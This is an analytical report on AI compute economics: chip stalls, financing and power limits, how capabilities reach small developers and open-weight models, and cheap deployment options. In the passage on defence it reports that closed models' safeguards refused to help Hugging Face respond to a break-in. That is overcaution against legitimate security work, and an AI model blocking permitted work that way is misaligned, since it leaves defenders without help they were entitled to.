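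Of the two cases, the export controls are closer to a stall, since a fixed legal limit stops the best permitted chip from getting much faster. But Chinese developers can follow the leaders, who would have nobody to copy in a worldwide stall. China's experience is therefore good evidence that developers can catch up using poor hardware, but much weaker evidence that the leaders could keep progressing at the same speed without better chips.

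### Whether the money will last

A gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, so even a developer that can get chips has to finance them. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. It didn't need to have the money itself. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies $34.5 billion of debt for Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres to house them.

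Most of this financing goes through companies set up for a single project. Each company borrows money to buy chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments go to the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers much of the loss. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, which had Broadcom's support and the right to earlier repayment, but wanted 8.5% on the part that had neither. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

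That looked less certain by November. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* argues that the main obstacles had shifted from equipment and energy to capital and politics. Small cloud companies that borrow to rent out AI chips were under the most pressure. The head of Nebius, one of these companies, described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed." CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15%, according to Patience. The largest companies could still borrow, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of debt, its first such sale since 2017.

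Higher interest rates raise the price of compute even when the chips stay the same. If an owner borrows $30,000 for a chip and repays it in equal yearly payments over four years, each payment is about $8,600 at 5.75% interest and $10,500 at 15%. This 22% increase cancels about six months of chip progress at the recent rate of 49% a year. Unlike the effect of a stall, it doesn't grow unless interest rates keep rising.

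Problems at small cloud companies can also affect the largest developers. Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for leasing a building. Another contract, worth up to $44.6 billion, depends on funding that the supplier, Nscale, had yet to secure. Together the two contracts make up about 9% of the roughly $895 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's amended prospectus.

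Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments range from at least $518 billion (Reuters, September) to up to $807 billion (MarketWatch, October). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the estimates rest on different filings and that MarketWatch's figure mixes firm commitments with possible spending. The yearly cost is more informative. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026. Anthropic can afford them only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, so a spending slowdown is a real possibility even while chips improve.

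OpenAI's plans are on a similar scale, at $750 billion according to Parekh's *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI forecasts internally that its data centres will grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, their power would grow 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than the threefold annual growth of the previous two years.

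### Power and permission to build

The electrical power of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or 9.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that their computing power rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million, or 17-fold. More efficient chips account for the difference. Without them, OpenAI would have needed about 3.4 gigawatts for the same computing power. A stall that also stopped gains in energy efficiency would therefore make developers run into the limits of the power supply sooner. (The two kinds of progress can come apart, since a chip may use less energy without costing less per calculation.)

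Power was already hard to get. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in April that other buyers had claimed all the power available through 2026. In June, the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Local opposition is another obstacle. According to Mint, slowing or stopping data-centre construction was one of the most prominent issues for voters in the November midterm elections.

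Announced capacity is a poor guide to what developers will get. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the Wall Street Journal that many companies had cancelled projects or built far less than they promised. Anthropic is trying to depend less on cloud companies that also compete with it. Under its Anthropic Direct plan, partners provide the land, power and daily operations while Anthropic leases the capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. This gives Anthropic more control over its data centres, but it still has to wait for the same grid connections.

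### Longer lead times

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI think that these delays will slow the growth of compute even if developers can pay. Their argument concerns lead time, the period between planning an AI model and releasing it. They estimate how the lead time changes as a developer invests more:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
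| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investment grows tenfold four times between $30 million and $300 billion, and the lead time rises from almost nothing to between four and five years. Edelman and Ho therefore estimate that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time.

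Longer waits slow the growth of compute because investors don't know what a much larger system will earn. They are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide on the next one. The longer each step takes, the later they can make that decision. When Edelman and Ho were writing, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030. With the longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expected it to do so around 2035.

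Edelman and Ho are confident about the direction of the effect but not its size. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a typical project of that scale takes up to two years. They also suggest that the true increase in lead time could be as low as four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", although their main estimate is a full year. At four months, the delay would be much shorter than five years.

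In 2026, growth sped up instead. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute as in 2025, well above the 2.2-fold rate that Edelman and Ho used. Lenders also didn't wait for Anthropic's revenue to take off before arranging much of the financing for its chips. But the forecast was mostly about the period when developers need new chip factories, and none has reached that point yet. The 2026 shortage also supports part of the argument, because it arose when demand grew faster than anyone could build capacity.

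Long lead times can cause a surplus of chips as well as a shortage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that several chipmakers are planning their production around the same few customers, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If demand falls short of chipmakers' expectations, prices will drop, and compute could get cheaper for a year or two even during a stall in chip technology.

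Over a longer period, a stall would lengthen lead times because developers would have to invest more for the same increase in compute. Suppose a developer wants ten times the compute in three years. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, this takes about 3.6 times the investment, which adds just under seven months to the lead time on Edelman and Ho's main estimate. In a stall, it takes ten times the investment and adds a year, about five months more than without the stall.

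### Forecasts of a slowdown, past and present

Compute has continued to grow despite earlier predictions that its growth would soon slow. In its 2022 report, CSET gave three reasons to expect a slowdown: training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models created data bottlenecks between processors. CSET thought it "almost certain" that developers could not overcome all three well enough to maintain the previous decade's growth. It expected them to turn to better algorithms, better hardware designs and more specialised systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

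CSET correctly predicted that growth in compute would slow, but the slowdown has been mild. CSET reported that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the best-known model of 2012, equivalent to 5.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. These periods overlap, so the two rates are not a clean before-and-after comparison, but growth has remained rapid.

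All three obstacles were real, but developers could overcome them by spending more, and for longer than CSET expected. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 brought in investors, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Engineers also learned to train models on far larger clusters, such as the first Colossus, which had over 100,000 H100s. CSET believed developers would turn away from using ever more compute, which was wrong for the largest companies but fits Chinese developers better, because they had to rely on efficiency when they couldn't buy the chips they wanted.

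Epoch AI's current forecast depends on a different limit, the world's total AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, but once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as the total. If they have 20% of the world's AI compute today and that share grows by a third each year, they will have about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

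Epoch AI suggests that the world might invest $1 trillion in AI infrastructure in 2027. Growing compute fourfold a year from then on would be extremely expensive. Investment would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year if chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, and fourfold a year if hardware progress stalled. If investors were unwilling to go beyond $5 trillion a year, they would reach that limit after about 17 months with improving chips and 14 months in a stall, so the stall would bring the slowdown in compute growth forward by only about three months.

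As in Nesov's forecast, the stall would matter much more after that. Companies would eventually spend the whole sum to replace old chips, which adds computing power only if the new chips are better.

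## How capabilities spread to developers with small budgets

The largest developers determine when a capability first appears. Most agent developers can't spend billions on compute, so they have to wait until it becomes cheap. A hardware stall would lengthen that wait, but costs would still fall as long as software kept improving.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe what a developer gets for its money with two functions, one inside the other:

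performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The hardware function f_h converts dollars into compute, and the algorithm function f_a converts that compute into performance, such as how accurately a model predicts text. A capability is something useful that a model can do once its performance is high enough, such as repairing a program.

When either function improves, developers can reach a given performance with less investment (the access effect) or get more performance from the same investment (the performance effect). An improvement that makes a capability affordable for a small developer therefore usually gives a large developer a better model too. GPT-3 is an early example of the access effect. It cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a 3.2-fold fall each year.

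To work out who gets a capability when, Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. Each spends the same amount every year, benefits equally from better chips and methods, and can use only the models it trains itself. The large investor reaches the capability first, then the company, then the individual. By that time, the large investor has moved on to something better. On these assumptions, the time a smaller developer has to wait depends on how much less it spends and how fast costs fall:

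wait = log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(factor by which costs fall each year)

### What remains when hardware stops improving

In a stall, f_h stays the same and only f_a improves. At the rates used earlier for running costs (threefold a year for software and 1.4-fold for chips), a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.35 million after three years if chips keep improving and $3.7 million if they don't. The table shows how long developers with smaller budgets would have to wait for the capability.

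| Training budget | Wait with improving chips | Wait in a stall |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| $1 million | 3.2 years | 4.2 years |
| $100,000 | 4.8 years | 6.3 years |
| $10,000 | 6.4 years | 8.4 years |

The stall makes every wait about 31% longer. A company with $1 million loses a year, and an individual with $10,000 loses two.

These delays are short only because most of the fall in cost comes from software progress. If a stall also meant that developers could run fewer experiments, and software progress slowed to 2.4-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, the company with $1 million would wait 5.3 years. If software progress stopped as well, the cost would hardly fall, apart from one-time savings such as lower profit margins on chips.

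Very small developers may also gain less from new methods, since some methods save a larger share of compute in large runs. This affects hobbyists more than start-ups, because a start-up with $1 million can buy about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP at the H800 rental price used earlier, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### What keeps large developers ahead

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a constant budget falls about seven months further behind the frontier each year if chips keep improving, and about ten months if hardware progress stalls. If investors stopped funding this growth, the lag would stop growing, so a spending slowdown would help small developers keep up even though it would delay advances at the frontier.

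Developers don't share methods equally either. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. As Pilz and colleagues note, such secrets still spread when employees change companies, when somebody leaks them or when another team makes the same discovery. Until a method spreads, only the developer that found it benefits.

Secrecy would hold small developers back more in a stall. When chips improve, anyone who buys or rents them benefits, even if leading developers keep their methods secret. Without better chips, a small developer depends entirely on better methods. If only half of software progress (on a logarithmic scale, or 1.7-fold a year) reached small developers, the company with $1 million would wait 5.2 years for the $100 million capability with improving chips and 8.4 years in a stall. The stall would therefore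 delay it by more than three years, compared with one year if all software progress reached it.

Performance ceilings help small developers catch up. A program that only has to recognise a fixed list of spoken commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words, so a leading developer that has reached this ceiling can't use its larger budget to stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues point out that the access effect continues once a ceiling is reached, while the performance effect fades. A hardware stall would delay small developers in reaching the ceiling without raising it.

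Some work for agents may have a practical ceiling of this kind. RedMonk, an analysis firm, argues that what matters is whether a model is good enough to be useful, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese news report. RedMonk takes the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November 2025 as one possible standard, and thinks open-weight models met it by April 2026, or July at the latest. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) likewise judges that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. But customers who get one task done cheaply often want a harder one done next, so this ceiling may keep rising.

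In direct competition, even a small advantage can matter a lot. A slightly better chess program wins most of its games, and a slightly faster trading program takes the profit before its rivals can act. A small developer whose agent trades against a leader's may earn little even if its agent is almost as good.

A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for example by building its model into products they already use or by using early profits to lower its costs. Pilz and colleagues call these winner-takes-all effects. They are hard to see in recent figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese models' share of companies' token use there rose from 4.5% at the start of 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, as @IT reports. But companies use OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, so its customers are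 probably less tied to one supplier than most.

### "Meek models" and diminishing returns

Pilz and colleagues leave open how large the leader's advantage will be. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that it will eventually shrink, even if the leader's budget keeps growing exponentially. The paper calls a model "meek" if a developer trains or runs it on a small budget.

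Their argument rests on a formula for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute in FLOP. However much compute a developer uses, the loss can't fall below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Ten times the compute removes only 30% of the loss above that floor, so a larger budget reduces the loss by less as a model gets closer to the floor.

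Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers that both start with $1,000. One spends $1,000 on every new model, while the other increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year. The difference between their losses first grows, because the second developer has ever more compute. It then shrinks, because both models approach the same floor and the second has less far to go. With g_i, g_h and g_a for the yearly growth factors of investment, hardware and algorithms, the gap is largest after this many years:

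t = ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) ÷ ln(g_h × g_a)] ÷ (0.155 × ln g_i)

This comes to about 3.3 years. If hardware stalls, g_h is 1 and the peak comes after 4.1 years. The gap is also about a fifth larger at its peak and shrinks more slowly afterwards:

| Years since both spent $1,000 | Gap in loss with improving chips | Gap in a stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
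| 10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

A gap of 0.2 means the larger model typically gives the correct next token about 22% more probability than the smaller one. After ten years, the difference is about 9% with improving chips and 16% in a stall. By this estimate, a stall prolongs the leader's advantage but doesn't make it permanent.

When the gap peaks depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. An older formula, with an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, moves the peak to about ten years after a developer's budget was last enough to train a leading model. For a budget of $1,000, that starting point was around 2017. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost, it was 2019, so under the main formula the gap should already have peaked.

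Users who only want to run a model should catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a user can run at a fixed price per token grows ninefold a year, which matches the slowest published estimate of how fast token prices fall. A model ten times as large corresponds to about 100 times the training compute, so the user can soon run the largest models available. If hardware progress stalled, growth would slow to about 6.4-fold a year.

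Prices from 2023 to 2025 broadly fit this. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens got much closer to the best model at any price. For training, the evidence is inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter count as a stand-in for training compute, and on that measure the gap seemed to stay the same or grow.

### When a small difference in loss matters

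Agents whose models differ only slightly in loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, so a model that learns to add correctly gains a new ability but improves its average loss only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues raise this objection themselves.

Small differences in accuracy at each step become large differences in success on long tasks. If any mistake ruins a 50-step task, a model that is 99% accurate at each step succeeds 61% of the time, while one that is 97% accurate succeeds only 22% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks that require several correct answers in a row and found that the large developer kept an advantage for longer when a task needed more answers.

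They also calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The answer is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss between the models. They use this to argue that the models become harder to distinguish over time. But even after ten years, when the gap is 0.09, the observer would need only about 30 tokens, while an agent may process hundreds of thousands in a single attempt.

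Another condition is that both developers train their models to predict the same kind of text. Agents also learn from their own attempts at tasks, and a richer developer can pay for more attempts and harder tasks. This kind of training has no obvious equivalent of the 1.7 floor, and Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their results apply to it. Their model therefore gives good reason to expect small developers to catch up in predicting text, but much weaker reason to expect them to catch up in building agents for long tasks.

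### How far behind open-weight models are

A small developer doesn't have to train a model if it can download one. It needs only enough money to run the model and perhaps adapt it. How long it waits for a capability depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

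The makers of these models often use far less compute than the leaders did. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 after about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Grok 4 had scored 147 about six months earlier, after roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 86 times as much. Better algorithms alone can't explain such a large saving in so short a time. Some of the gap may come from error in the Grok 4 estimate, which is speculative, or from xAI using its compute inefficiently. Later developers can also learn from the leaders' results.

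The lag may be greater for long agent tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this for cyberattacks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it can't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or failed to keep a long plan going.

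AISI's overall range of four to seven months was down from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

It is unclear whether the lag kept shrinking. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 93 days and Amazon's Ergo by 177. These estimates vary widely partly because they use different tests. A lag in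 months also changes suddenly whenever either side releases a new model.

Small developers may not always have free access to new models either. @IT reports that companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its parameters, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest Qwen 3.8-Max model. Developers of open-weight models often have no clear way to earn back what they spend on training. If hardware progress stalled, each more capable model would cost them more than they had planned, so fewer might release one for free.

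### What a four-month lag means when progress slows

The same lag means a smaller gap in capability when the frontier advances more slowly. In Epoch AI's comparison, a four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points, or 2 points a month. If the frontier advanced half as fast, the same lag would leave a gap of 4 points.

The next table uses the doubling times from the earlier forecasts to show the time horizon of an agent four months behind a leading agent that can do 12-hour tasks.

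| Budgets and chips | Doubling time | Follower's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing budgets, improving chips | 4 months | 6 hours |
| Fast-growing budgets, stalled chips | 5.1 months | 7 hours |
| Slow-growing budgets, improving chips | 12 months | 9.5 hours |
| Slow-growing budgets, stalled chips | 35 months | 11 hours |

If hardware progress stalled, a small developer would have tools closer to the best available, but worse than the ones it would have had otherwise.

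The lag might not stay at four months. Slower progress at the frontier shouldn't affect it much if followers trail because they need time to copy a method, train a model and release it. But if they have to wait until a model fits their budget, a stall would lengthen the lag by 31%, using the figures above, to a little over five months. In the second row of the table, that would bring the follower back down to about 6 hours and leave the gap as large as before.

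Recent events in China suggest that both causes matter. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the developer of the GLM models had allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. American companies had also made distillation harder. Together, these obstacles might widen the lag from 3–6 months to about 9 months. Unlike the chip restrictions, which affected only the followers, a worldwide stall would affect the leaders too.

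### Harmful capabilities spread the same way

An agent that can find and repair security flaws can usually exploit them too. Pilz and colleagues stress that the access effect spreads harmful capabilities along with useful ones. Large investors will probably encounter most harmful capabilities first, because they train the most capable models. As costs fall, more developers can reproduce these capabilities, which makes it harder for governments to supervise everyone who has them.

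The delay before developers with small budgets catch up gives others time to prepare. Software companies could use the best closed models to repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few large developers. It may be short. "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long," Lynch says in Murray's *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*.

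A stall would lengthen this period for anyone who has to train a dangerous model from scratch, by about a year for someone with a hundredth of the original budget, but it wouldn't delay anyone who can download one. AISI warns that once a developer has released a model's parameters, it can't withdraw them, monitor their use or stop people from removing the safeguards. A few capabilities may also need so little compute that chip prices hardly matter. AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

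Some rules for AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms weaken these rules whether or not chips improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after about two years a developer could match a model just above the limit with a tenth of the compute, and the rule wouldn't cover the new model. A stall would help in one respect, because 10^26 FLOP would still cost about $220 million after three years instead of $80 million, so the rule would continue to apply only to wealthy developers, who are easier to supervise.

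Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders can use better models, and more copies of them, to defend against weaker ones. Whether this works depends on the kind of attack. A model that predicts which chemicals are poisonous may not help much in finding an antidote. Defenders may also need open models. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, safeguards in closed models blocked the company's requests for help with its response, so it used a GLM model instead, according to @IT.

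Slower progress could make this kind of defence harder. If progress slowed and open-weight models stayed four months behind the frontier, defenders with the best closed models would still have four months to prepare, but their models would be only slightly better than the attackers'.

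## What a small developer can build when compute is expensive

Few small developers train a language model from scratch. Small teams can instead call a large developer's model over the internet, run an open-weight model themselves, adapt it to their own task, or train a small model on a larger one's outputs. They can also use coding agents for some of the programming they would otherwise hire people to do. None of this takes much training compute, so a hardware stall would affect small teams mainly through the price of inference and what large developers decide to release.

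### The part someone else has paid for

Training Kimi K2.5 would cost about $13 million at the H800 rental price used earlier, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. The research behind it probably cost several times more, since final training runs are usually a small part of research spending. A team that downloads the model pays none of these costs, whereas the price of each token from a closed model includes a small part of its developer's costs.

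A stall can't raise a bill that somebody has already paid, though it could make developers less willing to give away later models.

### Calling a model or hosting one

A team that uses an API pays by the token, so it needs no chips of its own and spends little while it has few customers. Prices for the same work vary a lot. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares five models on one software task. Four of them typically used 75,000 to 84,000 tokens per completed run, but the cost ranged from $0.0085 to $0.0922, almost entirely because their prices per token differed. The cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, completed the task. One task is weak evidence about harder work, but this result is a good reason to try a cheap model first.

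Hosting means renting or buying a chip and paying for it whether or not anyone is using it. It breaks even with an API at this volume:

tokens per month = rent per hour × hours per month ÷ API price per token

*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) applies this to an A100 that rents for $3.07 an hour, or $2,241 a month. To break even with an API that charges $0.60 per million tokens, the team would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month, but the chip processed only about 288 million, or 110 a second. The chip in the earlier batching example generated almost 4,300 a second for 50 short chats, which would be 11 billion a month. Hosting can therefore cost less than the API, but only for a team with enough customers to keep the chip busy.

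*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) finds that hosting the open model Mixtral becomes cheaper than using Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.5 to 2 requests a second, or four to five million requests a month. Most small teams don't have that many. Llama and Qwen models on a single chip broke even below one request a second, but this assumes that another user pays for half of the machine.

Developers with high volume can save a great deal by running models on their own hardware, though published figures can overstate the savings. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a conversational assistant would cost about $6 million a year through an API and $200,000 on the company's own hardware. The assistant handles on the order of 10 million turns a year, with up to three model calls per turn and about 8,200 tokens per call. At $3 per million input tokens and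 $15 per million output tokens, that traffic would cost about $0.8 million, so the $6 million figure must reflect several times more traffic or a much higher price. The hosting estimate includes hardware and power but not staff.

Besides cost, another reason to host a model is that downloaded weights stay the same, whereas an API provider can change its model, as *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) points out. The paper also reports that using small models to answer questions about databases cut costs 390-fold. Such questions can produce thousands of model calls at once, which is ideal for keeping a chip busy.

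### What runs on a gaming card

Some open-weight models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about seven months on tests of science and general knowledge, and a little over 12 months in LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch AI warns that the practical lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for well-known tests.

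It may be even longer for agents. Epoch AI assumed that the card stores the model's parameters at about 4 bits each and keeps 8,000 tokens of history. That history takes up 6.6 of the card's roughly 30 gigabytes, which leaves room for a model of up to 40 billion parameters. An agent's history of 128,000 tokens would take up about 106 gigabytes by itself, unless the model stored it more compactly.

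Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject up to late October 2026, has no newer measurement for consumer cards. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested a model of this size, Gemma-4-31B, as an agent on office-software tasks. The model completed 25% of them by clicking through web pages, compared with 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it could type commands instead, its success rate rose to 46%. A small team can make up part of the difference without extra compute by choosing a better way to connect the model to its tools.

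A gaming card pays for itself only with heavy use. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that a team processing a million tokens a day would need 24 years to recover the cost of an RTX 5090, while a team processing 30 million would need under ten months. The memory shortage could lengthen both periods by making cards more expensive, because chipmakers that use their factories for HBM make less of the memory that goes into graphics cards. The largest open models are too big for this kind of hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that Kimi K2 needs 16 A100s, which cost $240,000 in total.

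### Small models for routine steps

An agent doesn't have to use the same model for every step. Nvidia's position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that most of an agent's model calls are narrow and repetitive, so small models can handle them. It estimates that small models could replace 40 to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents, and that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The 40 to 70% comes from the authors' judgment of each agent's design, not from a test. Nvidia also has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells the cards on which people would run small models themselves. (It sells most of the chips for large models too.)

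*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether local models can handle some of the model calls in a home-automation system. Its agent calls a model to work out what the user wants, classify the action, pick the device, plan an automation and write code for it. The best all-round local model, Gemma4 26B, did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 on everything except writing code. The researchers then ran the system in a real building and had a person judge the results. Using Claude only for planning and code succeeded in 39 of 43 cases, the same as using it for every step, and cost $0.70 instead of $2.47. Using only local models succeeded in 35.

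Most of the saving came from the easy step of picking a device, which requires the model to read a list of everything in the building, about 28,000 tokens long. In offline tests, this step accounted for 81% of the spending on Claude. But the choice of small model matters for safety. One of them switched something on or off in 87% of cases where the user asked for a device that wasn't there. The results come from one system, and the local models' cost of zero leaves out the price of the computer.

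If a team can't tell in advance which steps are easy, it can try a small model first and use a large one when the small one fails. With s and L as the costs of a small and a large attempt, and p as the small model's success rate, the average cost is:

cost per task = s + (1 − p) × L

If a small model's attempt costs a fifth as much as a large model's and succeeds 60% of the time, trying the small model first and using the large one only after a failure saves the team 40%. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) estimated a smaller saving for coding in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*. They recorded two GLM models working on 466 software tasks, then calculated the effect of having the large one take over whenever the small one failed or ran out of time. This would have saved 16.4% of the chip time without solving fewer tasks. Knowing each task's difficulty beforehand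 would have increased the saving only slightly, to 17.9%. Most of the researchers work for AMD, which sells AI chips, but the saving is so modest that the estimate seems unlikely to be promotional.

A cheaper model can also cost more overall if people have to finish the tasks it fails. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), switching an agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate on 40 tasks by 27 percentage points and added 2.7 cents to the cost of each task. Each additional success therefore cost about ten cents, far less than most people would charge to finish the task by hand.

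### Fine-tuning

A team can make a small model better at one job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that job. The cheapest methods leave the original parameters alone. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the team adds a correction to some of the model's matrices:

new matrix = W + B × A

Suppose the weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096, which gives it 16.8 million parameters. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the correction BA has 131,000 parameters, less than 1% as many. The team trains only these, which takes much less memory than training W. Nvidia's *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that this training takes a few chip-hours and recommends using 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

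*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) uses fine-tuning to teach a model a whole procedure, such as the steps for handling a customer's request, so the model no longer has to read the procedure at every step. Generating the training examples cost about $40, and the training cost $10 to $40. The savings over giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the procedure as text would cover this within 500 conversations. That assumes a token from the hosted fine-tuned model costs 65 times less than one from Claude, which requires keeping the chip that runs the model busy.

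A stall would hardly affect this kind of training. If chips would otherwise have become three times as cost-effective, the stall would cost the team less than $30. Good examples are harder to get than chip time, and the team must retrain the model whenever the procedure changes.

### Distillation and the disputes over it

Those examples often come from a larger model, which makes this a form of distillation. DeepSeek published several small models that learned from the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores:

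| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics but little more than a third on the competition problems. Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities, but expects much larger savings for anyone who needs only a few of those abilities. This suits small teams, which usually want an agent for one purpose. For long tasks, a distilled model would probably still need its own reinforcement learning.

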